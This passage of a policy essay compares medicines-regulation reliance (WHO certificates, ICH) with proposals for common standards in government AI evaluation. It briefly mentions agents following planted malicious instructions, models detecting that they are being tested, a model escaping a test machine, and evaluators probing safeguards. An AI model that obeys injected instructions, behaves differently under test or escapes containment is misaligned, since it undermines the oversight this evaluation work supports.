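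A common scale requires further agreement, starting with what to compare the model to. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 18% with what is on the internet today, including older AI models, and 25% with the new model. The uplift is 15 points by the first comparison and 7 by the second. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the advantage of capturing the total effect of a series of small improvements, each of which might look harmless compared with the one before. A ministry that wants to know how much difference this release will make would prefer today's baseline. Evaluators could report both figures, as long as they label which baseline each one uses.

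The scale also has to cover the limits that governments set. A saturated test can't show whether a model exceeds a limit above the test's range, and a test on which every model scores zero can't help a very cautious government, whose limit may be below that range.

A common scale is probably enough for a decision that mainly affects a country's own people, such as whether its hospitals may use a model. The case for common thresholds is stronger when the harm crosses borders. If Norway approves a risky heart drug, the patients are mostly Norwegian, but if a tolerant country allows the release of a model that helps people make a virus, everyone is exposed, including people in countries that banned it. A cautious government could see from the common scale that the model was over its limit, but blocking it at home would do little to stop an attacker abroad. The government could also try to persuade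 the tolerant country to lower its limit.

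## Does reliance require common standards?

Medicines regulators share standards and rely on one another, but they might be able to do the second without the first. The claim that they couldn't rests on an argument with three premises:

1. An authority that relies on a foreign finding must judge whether the finding answers its own question.
2. It can judge this only if the finding is legible, meaning that an outside reviewer can tell what the evaluators did, what they found and what follows.
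3. Findings are legible only where the evaluators and their readers share standards.

If all three are true, reliance requires common standards. The first is nearly always true, but the other two have large exceptions.

### Whose question the finding answers

The relying authority is responsible for its own decision, so it has to check at least that the foreign reviewers examined the same product and that their conclusions hold locally. A shelf life set for European conditions doesn't show how long a tablet will last in Jakarta, where the air is hotter and damper. Similarly, if a British institute finds that a model gives sound medical advice in English, Zambia's health ministry still doesn't know how good the advice is in Bemba.

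Under recognition, one authority accepts another's decision without assessing the product itself. WHO still expects the accepting authority to have evidence that the other's requirements are sufficient to meet its own. The FDA gathered such evidence when it assessed each European inspectorate, making one judgement about each inspectorate instead of one about every factory.

The first premise requires more for some questions than for others. An official needs temperature data to judge whether a tablet will last two years in local warehouses, but needs only a yes or no, and a reason to trust the regulator, when the question is whether a competent regulator has approved it. Many countries have long relied on other regulators' approvals in this way.

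### A certificate in place of a review

WHO's Certification Scheme for medicines in international trade began in 1969, 21 years before regulators and companies founded ICH. Suppose a company wants to sell a Belgian antibiotic in Benin. Under the current version of the scheme, Benin's regulator asks for a certificate of a pharmaceutical product, and the company applies to the Belgian regulator for one. The Belgian regulator fills in a standard form covering the antibiotic's licence, marketing status and factory inspections, and the company forwards the form to Benin. The Belgian regulator does not have to supply anything else.

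The form contains no trial results and no account of the Belgian reviewers' reasoning. IFPMA's *CPP Network Training Toolkit* (2021) recommends that countries asking for the certificate not ask for the full dossier as well. WHO names Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon and Haiti among the countries that use certificates in place of all or part of their own review. In DIA Global Forum's *Efficient Regulatory Reliance*, WHO's Samvel Azatyan calls the scheme the first reliance tool and says it is most useful where the importing country lacks the staff for a full assessment.

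Larger markets use the certificate too. Rodier, Bujar and colleagues (2020), in *Use of the Certificate for Pharmaceutical Products (CPP)*, found that 14 of 18 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, officially required it for every new drug. Some of these countries may have used it only to confirm the results of their own review, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it.

Countries that used the certificate instead of a review relied on findings they could not read. The second premise is therefore wrong about what regulators do.

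The scheme did have some common standards, though. The World Health Assembly endorsed a set of GMP rules in the same 1969 resolution, and a country that issues certificates must hold its factories to rules consistent with WHO's. All participants are also supposed to use the same form, and WHO no longer counts a certificate with a deleted section as valid under the scheme. So the scheme is evidence that countries can rely on one another without shared test methods or a shared dossier format, but not that they can do so without any common standards.

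### When certificates misled

A defender of the second premise could reply that these countries relied on certificates, but not soundly. This reply has some merit. According to *World Health Certification Scheme on Drugs* (2004), an editorial in an East African pharmacy journal, a regulator could not put an adverse comment on a certificate unless the manufacturer agreed, and often wrote "Information not given". Exporting governments also wanted to promote their exports. The editorial describes paracetamol tablets that turned grey with fungus months after they reached Kenya. The importer ended up in court, but the authority that had certified the tablets could not be held to account. Azatyan recalls that under the paper system anyone could fabricate a certificate, add the WHO logo and fax it.

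The Gambia had a much worse case in 2022, when children who had taken imported syrups developed acute kidney injury. A parliamentary committee heard that inspectors had found the syrups satisfactory on arrival "because all the products came with the required certificate", according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* reports that laboratory tests later found two toxic solvents in four products from one Indian company. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* attributes at least 60% of the cases to the contaminated medicines.

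A more legible review probably wouldn't have helped. A dossier describes how a company is supposed to make a syrup, and a reviewer who understood every page could still have approved a syrup whose later batches contained a poisonous ingredient. A laboratory test on arrival could have caught the contamination. The problems in the editorial and the forged faxes were reasons to distrust whoever issued the certificate, and they also had little to do with test methods.

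An importing country can learn which regulators to trust by testing the medicines they certify, without reading their reviews. Suppose two exporting countries each offer it 100 medicines, ten of them bad. The first country's regulator refuses to certify nine of the bad ones, and the second's certifies everything. The certificates look identical, but one of the first regulator's 91 certified medicines is bad, compared with ten of the second's 100. If the importing country tests 30 certified medicines from each at random, it has a 33% chance of finding a bad one from the first country and a 98% chance of finding one from the second. After a few years of testing, it will have a good idea of how reliable each regulator's certificates are.

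Nigeria's drug regulator acted on its own experience and banned at least 25 Indian companies from exporting to the country, according to *Pilot Study of Essential Drug Quality in Two Major Cities in India*. The study also questions whether Indian export certificates involved enough oversight.

### Following an unfamiliar method

According to WHO, reliance does not require common standards. Its 2021 guidance calls harmonisation an important enabler, but adds that an authority, especially one with limited capacity, can still rely on another whose standards differ. In December 2025, IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* likewise stated that full harmonisation is not a prerequisite for reliance.

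Both statements are weaker than they might seem. IFPMA represents drug companies that want quicker approvals with fewer local demands, and it recommends that they submit dossiers in the ICH format. Even if full harmonisation is unnecessary, some may still be needed. WHO lists differences in evidentiary standards and the level of detail in regulators' reports among the possible barriers to reliance. It also advises countries to rely on authorities that apply international standards, and says the reference authority's standards should be at least as high as the relying authority's.

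Colombia shows why that last condition matters. The FDA and the EMA sometimes approve an innovative drug on the basis of phase 2 trials, the mid-sized trials that usually come before the large ones that confirm a benefit. Colombia generally wants more mature data, according to Rodier and colleagues. An early FDA approval therefore may not be enough for Colombia's regulator, even if it trusts the FDA completely.

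A more basic problem with the third premise is that a detailed report can make an unfamiliar method understandable. Suppose an institute runs a model five times on each of 100 hacking exercises and reports an average success rate of 30%. Another government's ministry is more worried about an attacker who gets five tries. If the institute publishes the result of every run, the ministry's analyst can count the exercises that the model solved at least once. The two governments don't have to agree on a standard number of attempts.

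If the institute publishes only the average, the analyst cannot work out how many exercises the model would solve given five tries at each. The model may solve the same 30 exercises every time, in which case five tries would still solve only 30. Or, as in the earlier example, it may have a 30% chance on every exercise, and five tries would solve about 83.

But the analyst has to know that the number of attempts matters, and she has to do the count herself. With a common standard, she could look up the five-attempt score. Common standards let people read findings faster and with less experience. This claim is weaker than the third premise but much more plausible.

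WHO's remark about limited capacity makes sense if an authority with few experts only wants to know what the other regulator decided. If it were also trying to follow how that regulator reached its decision, different standards ought to hurt it most, because it is the least able to understand an unfamiliar method.

### Verdicts and evidence

"Reliance" covers two activities. An authority can adopt another authority's conclusion that a product is acceptable, or it can reuse the evidence behind that conclusion and reach its own.

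| | Borrowing a verdict | Reusing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority takes | "Approved" or "refused" | Measurements, trial results and reviewers' findings |
| What it needs | A reason to trust the institution, and proof that the product is the same | A legible report, staff who can read it, and a reason to trust the data |
| Clearest example | WHO's certificate | The OECD system for laboratory safety studies |
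| Where it fails | The institution is careless, or tolerates risks that the relying country would not | The report leaves out how the test was done, or the test doesn't fit local conditions |

Of the two examples in the table, the OECD system standardises more. Countries that use the certificate share a form and rules for factories, while the OECD system also needs common test guidelines, GLP and checks on inspectors. This is consistent with the idea that reusing evidence takes more common standards than accepting another regulator's decision.

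Most reliance combines accepting another body's conclusions with doing some checks independently. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, for example, a country normally accepts the existing conclusion on whether a medicine works but checks the stability data itself if its climate is different.

Relying on other regulators' decisions gets harder when trusted regulators disagree, as the FDA and the EMA did over Yartemlea. A country with no reviewers could wait or follow the agency it usually follows, but it couldn't judge which agency had the better argument.

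### Two countries and a hundred medicines

Two hypothetical countries each receive applications for 100 medicines a year. The first has a clerk but no reviewers. The second has four reviewers, who each work 200 days a year, or 800 days in all. A competent foreign regulator has already examined every medicine.

Suppose the foreign regulator has approved all 100 medicines and written its reports to shared standards. The clerk confirms that each approval is genuine and that the product is the same, and the first country accepts them all. The second country's reviewers need ten days per medicine to check whether the foreign conclusions hold locally, so they have time to check only 80. They accept the other 20 on trust.

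Now suppose the regulator uses methods and a format that nobody else uses. The clerk's work doesn't change, because the clerk doesn't read the reports. The reviewers need 30 days per medicine, so they can check only 26 and accept the other 74 on trust. They will miss more problems with labels and shelf lives, but all the medicines still reach patients.

Finally, suppose the foreign regulator publishes its findings but doesn't say whether a medicine is acceptable. The clerk can't use the findings, so the reviewers have to weigh the benefits and risks themselves, which takes 50 days when the methods are familiar and 150 when they are not.

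| What the foreign regulator provides | No reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, shared standards | Accepts 100 on trust | Checks 80, accepts 20 on trust |
| Approvals, unfamiliar methods | Accepts 100 on trust | Checks 26, accepts 74 on trust |
| Findings only, shared standards | Decides none | Decides 16, leaves 84 undecided |
| Findings only, unfamiliar methods | Decides none | Decides 5, leaves 95 undecided |

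The working times are invented, and in both cases reviewers take three times as long when the methods are unfamiliar. The country can rely on the foreign regulator's approval for medicines its reviewers don't get to, but if there are only findings, it has no approval to rely on. The time that shared standards save then determines how many decisions it can make.

The country without reviewers is an extreme case of a common problem. WHO (2026) estimates that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines.

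### Do AI institutes issue verdicts?

Government AI institutes mostly publish findings. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, the government said the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. The American institute doesn't license models either.

In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to a verdict. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is a strong warning, but the institute didn't say what rate would be acceptable, so a foreign ministry would still have to decide whether the American models were safe enough for its purposes.

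The EU's AI Office can require changes to a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. A ministry in Lusaka therefore can't tell from a model's availability in Europe whether the office has examined it and been satisfied or hasn't examined it yet.

China comes closer to an approval system. Its internet regulator requires companies to register most public chatbots after a security assessment. The assessment mostly covers what the chatbot says, including on political topics, so another government would learn little from a registration about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

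Whenever developers release a model, they are judging their own product. METR's view that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe is closer to what a foreign government would want, but it doesn't cover whether a hospital should use the models.

A government can rely on findings alone. WHO's definition of reliance includes giving weight to "any other authoritative information" as well as to another authority's assessments. But a ministry that wants to use an AI institute's work is in the position described in the last two rows of the table. Shared standards may therefore matter more for AI than they did for medicines, because the countries that joined WHO's scheme in 1969 could at least rely on another authority's approval.

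This applies mainly to reassuring findings, because a reader can act on a demonstrated danger without knowing how the institute found it.

### Asking for a verdict instead

The inference may also lead to the wrong remedy. If what's missing is a verdict, an institute could supply one, and that would help a country without reviewers far more than common standards would. The clerk in the thought experiment couldn't decide anything from findings, even if the methods were familiar. An institute could tell a ministry, "This version is suitable for drafting tax letters in English, but don't use it to diagnose patients," without first agreeing on methods with nine other institutes.

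An AI institute, or several together, could publish a list of models and the uses they suit without having legal power to approve any of them. WHO already does something similar for health products. It can't license a medicine in any country, but it says its prequalification programme had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025. Eswatini took WHO's listing into account when it allowed lenacapavir into the country.

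This objection defeats the claim that no state can soundly rely on another's work until AI evaluation has common methods. If an institute were willing to give advice, a ministry with good reason to trust it could act on that advice now.

A good reason to trust another body's verdicts can be hard to get. An importing country can test 30 medicines to find out whether a regulator's certificates are reliable. It could do something similar for everyday uses of AI, for example by having tax officials check a few hundred letters. It can't do this for a verdict that a model won't help anybody make a biological weapon, because attempts are rare and secret, and a long period without an attack would be about as likely whether the institute was careful or careless. Outsiders therefore have to judge the institute by how it works, so somebody still needs to read its reports.

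WHO assesses medicines regulators so that small countries such as Zambia don't have to, and a few specialists could likewise assess AI institutes on behalf of many governments. Sharing some standards across the institutes would make the specialists' job easier, but they could also learn each institute's methods separately. That is far more manageable with about a dozen institutes than it would be with thousands of drug companies.

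Institutes also have reasons to avoid giving verdicts. An institute will get some of the blame if a model it called suitable causes harm, and it may lose a developer's voluntary cooperation if it calls a model unsuitable. Verdicts about narrow, low-risk uses would be the easiest to give and check. For the most dangerous capabilities, governments will probably have only findings for some time, and the case for common standards is much stronger there.

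## How medicines standards were made, and whether AI evaluation could have its own

The founders of ICH expected to finish in three or four years. They saw little point in negotiating a treaty for such a short project, according to Berman's *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (2011). Thirty-six years later, ICH is still writing and revising guidelines, and it has become the obvious model for common standards in AI evaluation.

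### From proposal to guideline

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic. The Assembly, where all the members meet, chooses new topics once a year, according to *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020). A working group of up to 25 people then starts drafting the text.

| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The working group writes a technical document | The group's topic leaders |
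| 2 | The document becomes a draft guideline | All members, including the industry associations, then the regulators alone |
| 3 | Regulators collect comments in their own regions, and the group revises the draft | The regulators' experts in the group |
| 4 | The draft becomes final | The regulators alone |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home | That regulator |

The latest revision of E6, the ICH guideline on Good Clinical Practice, took seven years. ICH chose the topic in June 2019 and adopted the last part, Annex 2, in June 2026, as reported in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The annex covers newer kinds of trial, such as those run partly outside the clinic. The EU usually publishes a final guideline about six months before enforcing it, so European companies will probably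 have had at least seven and a half years from the choice of topic before the annex applies to them.

Consultation takes up much of the time. ICH published the draft of Q1, the stability guideline, in April 2025, and most people had until the end of July to comment (*ICH*, 2025). The Assembly adopted the final text almost 16 months after that deadline, although chemists had used many of its numbers for decades.

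### Who decides

When ICH began, regulators and drug companies had equal numbers of seats in the working groups and on the committee that ran the project, and they decided by consensus. Only the regulators signed the final guideline, but if an industry association objected strongly, they could agree to send the text out for more consultation. The industry's international federation provided the secretariat, and the American, European and Japanese industry associations paid for it.

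Regulators had practical reasons for wanting companies to take part. According to Berman, industry did 95% of drug development, so regulators often learned about new science from the companies they supervised. Companies also knew which differences between countries cost them the most. The FDA welcomed the help because it was short of money and AIDS activists were demanding faster approvals.

ICH gave regulators the final say over guidelines in 2012 and became a non-profit association under Swiss law in October 2015. According to slides by the Assembly's chair (Lindström-Gommers (2016), in *ICH Reform*), the aims of the 2015 reform included a clearer line between regulators and industry in decisions, participation by more countries, and less dependence on industry money. All members were to pay fees. The Assembly still tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote on a guideline, only regulators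 can take part. By June 2021, regulators made up 12 of the 18 members, compared with three of the original six.

Drug company experts still help write the text in Step 1, though, and can influence it a great deal without a vote in Step 4.

### How membership spreads the guidelines

ICH can't force a country to adopt its guidelines, but a regulator must implement three of them before it can join: Q1 on stability, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on clinical trials. According to Lindström-Gommers's slides, it must also have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts to working groups. It also needs a plan for implementing all the other guidelines, according to SB E-news (2025), which reported Nigeria's admission in November 2025. South Africa joined at the same meeting. By June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers.

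In return, a new member gets a vote and can appoint experts to the groups that write the next guidelines. ICH also commissions surveys of how far members have implemented the guidelines, and uses the results to judge whether newer members qualify for election to its Management Committee (Eglovitch, 2024, *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*).

Drug companies are under more direct pressure than regulators. Once a regulator has adopted Q1, a company that ignores it without a good reason may not get its medicine approved.

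### Lower standards, and other people's standards

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed studied how ICH set standards for toxicity testing in the 1990s. They argue that regulators and companies justified weaker tests by appealing to innovation and progress, and that the science did not support their claim that patients would benefit.

ICH chose nine months for long-term dog studies instead of the FDA's usual twelve. If a drug first damages dogs' kidneys in month ten, the shorter study will miss it. How much this matters depends on how often the last three months reveal something new. Companies held many of the studies needed to find out, and they also stood to save money from a shorter test.

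ICH's anniversary publication takes the opposite view, that ICH raised standards for manufacturers and issued guidelines on testing medicines for children and older people, whose needs regulators had neglected. Most of its contributors worked for ICH's members, so they aren't neutral. But both sides could be right, because ICH could have loosened toxicity testing while tightening other requirements. Abraham and Reed's study covers one field in one decade, before regulators gained the final say.

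A second criticism is that poorer countries ended up with rules they hadn't written. WHO already had a mandate to set international standards for medicines, but ICH's founders bypassed it because they considered it slow and too many of its members could block a decision. The United States, Europe and Japan had about 95% of the market for new drugs, and most other countries were more interested in generics. These were reasonable arguments for a small group as long as the guidelines applied only to its members, but the guidelines spread much further. Dagron (2019), in *Global harmonization through public-private partnership*, describes how ICH's non-binding guidelines turned into global standards. Berman (2012), in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation*, notes that developing countries outside ICH adopted them too.

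The MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, called this a kind of "creeping privatization" of international regulation. At the 2014 World Health Assembly, India and China objected to references to ICH in a resolution on medicines regulation. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that took their side, argued that "harmonisation" meant rules written by industry to keep out generic competitors.

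A rule can have that effect even if nobody intends it. If a new test costs $200,000 per medicine, that is 0.2% of annual sales for a brand that earns $100 million a year, but 40% for a generic that earns $500,000. The article *India blocks further Expansion of the ICH Harmonisation* replies that separate national rules can make medicines more expensive without making them safer. A small generic company that exports to five countries, for example, might have to pay for five versions of a test.

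ICH has since admitted some of its critics. China's regulator had joined and won a seat on the Management Committee by 2018. Still, in May 2021 the founding and long-standing members supplied 441 of the 759 experts in the working groups, or 58%. Members pay for their own travel to meetings, so a poor country can have a vote but little influence over the drafts.

### What ICH had that AI lacks

At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), Mike Ward, who managed international programmes at Canada's health ministry, said ICH succeeded because it brought together a few regulators of similar ability who were committed to using the guidelines they wrote. He also thought it important that industry took part.

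The FDA could refuse to approve a medicine, and before the mid-1980s it hardly consulted foreign regulators. According to Berman, companies abroad followed its rules anyway because they wanted to sell in the largest market. A single powerful regulator can therefore create an international standard without a committee.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having that power over AI, although it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. American testing is voluntary, including under the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Developers therefore don't need a licence to sell their models and can't lose one for ignoring the Network's guidance, though they risk criticism.

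Governments could have some leverage as customers. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model that came without an evaluation report in an agreed format, and if several ministries did the same, developers would probably start supplying the reports. This would work for software that governments buy, such as tools for hospitals or for drafting tax letters, but it would do little to stop attackers from using models to build weapons, because they don't get their models through government purchasing.

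ICH also needed only three markets to agree. AI has some advantages here, since far fewer companies make the most advanced models than make drugs. But the government institutes are less evenly matched than ICH's founders were. Some can run difficult tests of a model's hacking ability, while others have mostly translated tasks and graded answers. Borders also stop software less effectively than drugs, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them even in a country whose government would have rejected the model.

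The science of testing was more settled for ICH than it is for AI evaluation, at least for some kinds of test. Chemists in all three regions already ran stability studies and mostly had to agree on the details. ICH wrote principles instead of numbers where the science left more room for judgement, as in clinical trials. AI evaluators know how to calculate a margin of error, but they don't know how much elicitation is enough or how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. If a standard set numbers for these now, they would mostly be guesses.

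Finally, a company that changes a medicine after approval has to tell the regulator, and the tablets it has already sold stay the same. AI developers can change a model much more easily. If an institute takes six weeks to test a model and the developer updates it every four weeks, the tested version will be out of date before the report appears.

A standard could deal with this by requiring a short test after every update. An institute might run 400 questions on the original model and get 83%, then run 400 similar questions on the new version. The margin of error for the difference between the two scores is:

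1.96 × √(2 × 0.83 × 0.17/400) = 5.2 percentage points

If the score moves by more than about five points, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the institute should repeat its full set of tests. A smaller change wouldn't prove that the update was harmless, because the developer might have weakened a safeguard that the questions don't test. The institute would also need to try to get past the safeguards a few times.

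AI therefore meets none of ICH's conditions fully. The biggest problem is probably that no regulator can refuse approval, because this also weakens the commitment Ward thought important. The unsettled science limits what a standard can contain, but it doesn't prevent governments from agreeing on the parts evaluators already understand.

### Who is writing AI standards

The Network, NIST and the EU's AI Office have done most of the work described so far. Of the three, only the AI Office has legal power over developers. The Network plans to cover agents next, and NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until February 2027.

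The Network produced its first guidance 20 months after governments founded it, while ICH took about three years to produce its first stability guideline, Q1A. The comparison makes the Network look better than it should, because companies had to meet Q1A's conditions to sell medicines, whereas the Network has only given advice.

The main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have one called JTC 21. In 2006, ICH decided to stop developing technical specifications alone and to work on them with standards organisations, so that other parts of the health system could use the same formats. A similar division of work might suit AI. Government institutes could decide what an evaluation report has to contain, and a standards committee could turn that list into a file format that any institute's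 software can read.

### Three ways to organise the work

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, introduced earlier, has the broadest plan. (It appeared on the OECD's policy site but doesn't represent the organisation's official views.) Under the roadmap, evaluators would:

1. balance common tests against local languages, cultures and uses;
2. test systems throughout their lives, not just before release;
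3. train qualified examiners and explain results to ordinary users;
4. adapt tests to whether a company builds a model or only puts it to use;
5. draw on companies, governments, academics and civil society, and build on existing work.

The existing work includes NIST's "Zero Draft" project, which is meant to speed up the writing of standards.

These are sensible aims, but the plan has no deadlines and no rule for resolving disagreements between participants. Companies and civil society groups might well disagree about how many hours of elicitation to require. ICH spent years working out who should make the final decision on questions like that.

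Another approach is to divide the drafting among the institutes. The Network's July guidance did not cover five kinds of evaluation, including agentic tests and uplift studies. One team drafting them in turn, at 20 months each, would need more than eight years. Five institutes working in parallel could have drafts in under two years. ICH works in parallel on a much larger scale, with 34 working groups averaging 22 experts each in May 2021.

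An institute that drafts a standard alone might build its own habits into it, so at least two others, including one with a small budget, should try the draft on a real model before the Network adopts it. The institutes should also avoid dividing the work so neatly that they rarely meet. According to ICH, regulators who worked together on guidelines came to trust one another, and this led to reliance and shared reviews. If that is right, some of the benefit attributed to common standards came from the meetings.

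The third approach starts with the EU's AI Act, which already requires "standardised protocols" for evaluations but doesn't specify them. The AI Office could set up a task force of evaluators to write these protocols. Developers would have a legal reason to follow them, as drug companies did with the FDA's rules. Other governments could then use the results without persuading developers to run separate tests.

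This would probably be the fastest way to get a standard that companies follow. But it would also repeat ICH's early mistake, because Kenya or Brazil would receive rules written for Europe. The AI Office could reduce the problem by giving evaluators from other regions some of the task force's seats and paying their costs. The chance to point out early that a test doesn't work in Swahili would matter more to them than a vote.

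### What could go wrong

AI tests can go out of date within months, so seven years is too long to spend agreeing on one. Even approving a single method can be slow. The Critical Path Institute, an American non-profit, brought together more than a thousand scientists and 41 companies to develop methods and measurements for drug trials. By the 2013 workshop, the FDA had approved only three of its standards, the European agency six and Japan's regulator one, according to the Institute of Medicine.

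Some parts of a test go out of date faster than others. A set of chemistry questions may be useless in a year, while the formula for a margin of error will still be correct in 2050. Evaluators could put the lasting parts in a standard and keep the questions, attack methods and minimum budgets in an annex that a small group revises every few months. ICH does something similar with its medical dictionary, MedDRA. Separate organisations maintain it under the supervision of an ICH committee, so new terms don't have to go through ICH's five-step guideline process.

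A standard could also entrench a weak test. If governments had standardised the easier form of the virology test described earlier, developers could have passed an official test that did not show o3 was better than o1. A company with a better method would have had little reason to pay for it, and officials might have stopped asking questions once they saw the score.

It would help if official tests expired, perhaps after 12 months, unless evaluators confirmed that they still distinguished between models. The standard should also let evaluators use a better method if they justify it, as ICH's guidelines do. Even a good committee makes mistakes, as ICH did with its guideline for hot countries.

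A harder problem is that developers may write their own rules. They know more about their models than governments do, so a committee without them would probably write tests that don't work. But they also benefit from undemanding tests, as drug companies benefited from shorter toxicity studies. Limiting elicitation to 20 hours would cost a developer less than requiring at least 80, and would make a reassuringly low score more likely.

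ICH's current rules are a good starting point for AI evaluation. Developers could help draft the standards, but only governments could adopt them. The governments would need enough expertise of their own to recognise a weak clause, and they should pay for the secretariat. They should also include independent evaluators and civil society groups in the drafting, because the important choices have often been made by the time a public consultation starts. Patients had no seat when ICH began, partly because people thought the subject was too technical for them.

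The United States and China may also refuse to share tests. A good hacking test reveals some of what its makers know, and either government might think sharing it would help a rival. China isn't a member of the Network.

Rivalry didn't stop regulators from working together through ICH. According to Berman, the FDA accused European officials in the late 1980s of building a "fortress Europe", then joined them partly because it feared losing influence. China went from objecting to ICH to helping run it within four years. But these disputes were mostly about trade, and neither side worried that the other could use drug stability data to attack its infrastructure.

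The two countries could still agree on some things without sharing any test questions. Both would benefit if every laboratory checked that its test machines were cut off from the internet, because a model that escapes from a test in one country can damage computers in the other. They could also report the number of attempts and the hours of elicitation in the same way. This would fall well short of reliance, because neither country would necessarily believe the other's results.

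### Which standard could come first

ICH issued a test method first, then rules of conduct, and only later a common format. AI evaluators will probably develop theirs in a different order.

| Kind of standard | Early ICH example | Main obstacle for AI | A plausible date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Stability testing, 1993 | Unsettled science | Basic automated tests in 2027; agents and uplift studies from 2028 |
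| Rules of conduct | Clinical trials, 1996 | Nobody inspects the evaluators | Written rules in 2027; regular inspections from 2028 or later |
| Reporting format | The CTD, 2000 | Developers have little reason to adopt it | 2027 |
| How much evidence is enough | Generic tablets and capsules, 2024 | Governments accept different risks | A common scale around 2030; common thresholds perhaps never |

The dates are rough guesses, and they assume that governments put real effort into the work.

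A reporting format could come first, because institutes can adopt one without changing how they run their tests. It will also remain useful through most changes in the science, because evaluators will need to know the model version and the number of attempts for any test.

Basic rules of conduct would take little longer to write and may do more good. ICH seems to consider such rules essential, since two of the three guidelines it requires of new members are mainly about conduct. A rule that someone must check a test machine's internet connection before every run doesn't depend on unsettled science, but someone would have to inspect the records, perhaps the outside auditors that AI companies are starting to hire.

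Standards for evaluation methods will come in stages. The Network and NIST could turn their advice on automated tests into firm requirements fairly soon, for example by setting a minimum number of repeated runs. For elicitation and uplift, they should wait until they have a few years of reports in a common format to learn from.

Governments will take longest to agree on how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how much risk each will accept as well as on the science. Those with very different AI industries are unlikely to settle on one threshold by 2030, but by then they may at least be measuring the danger on the same scale.
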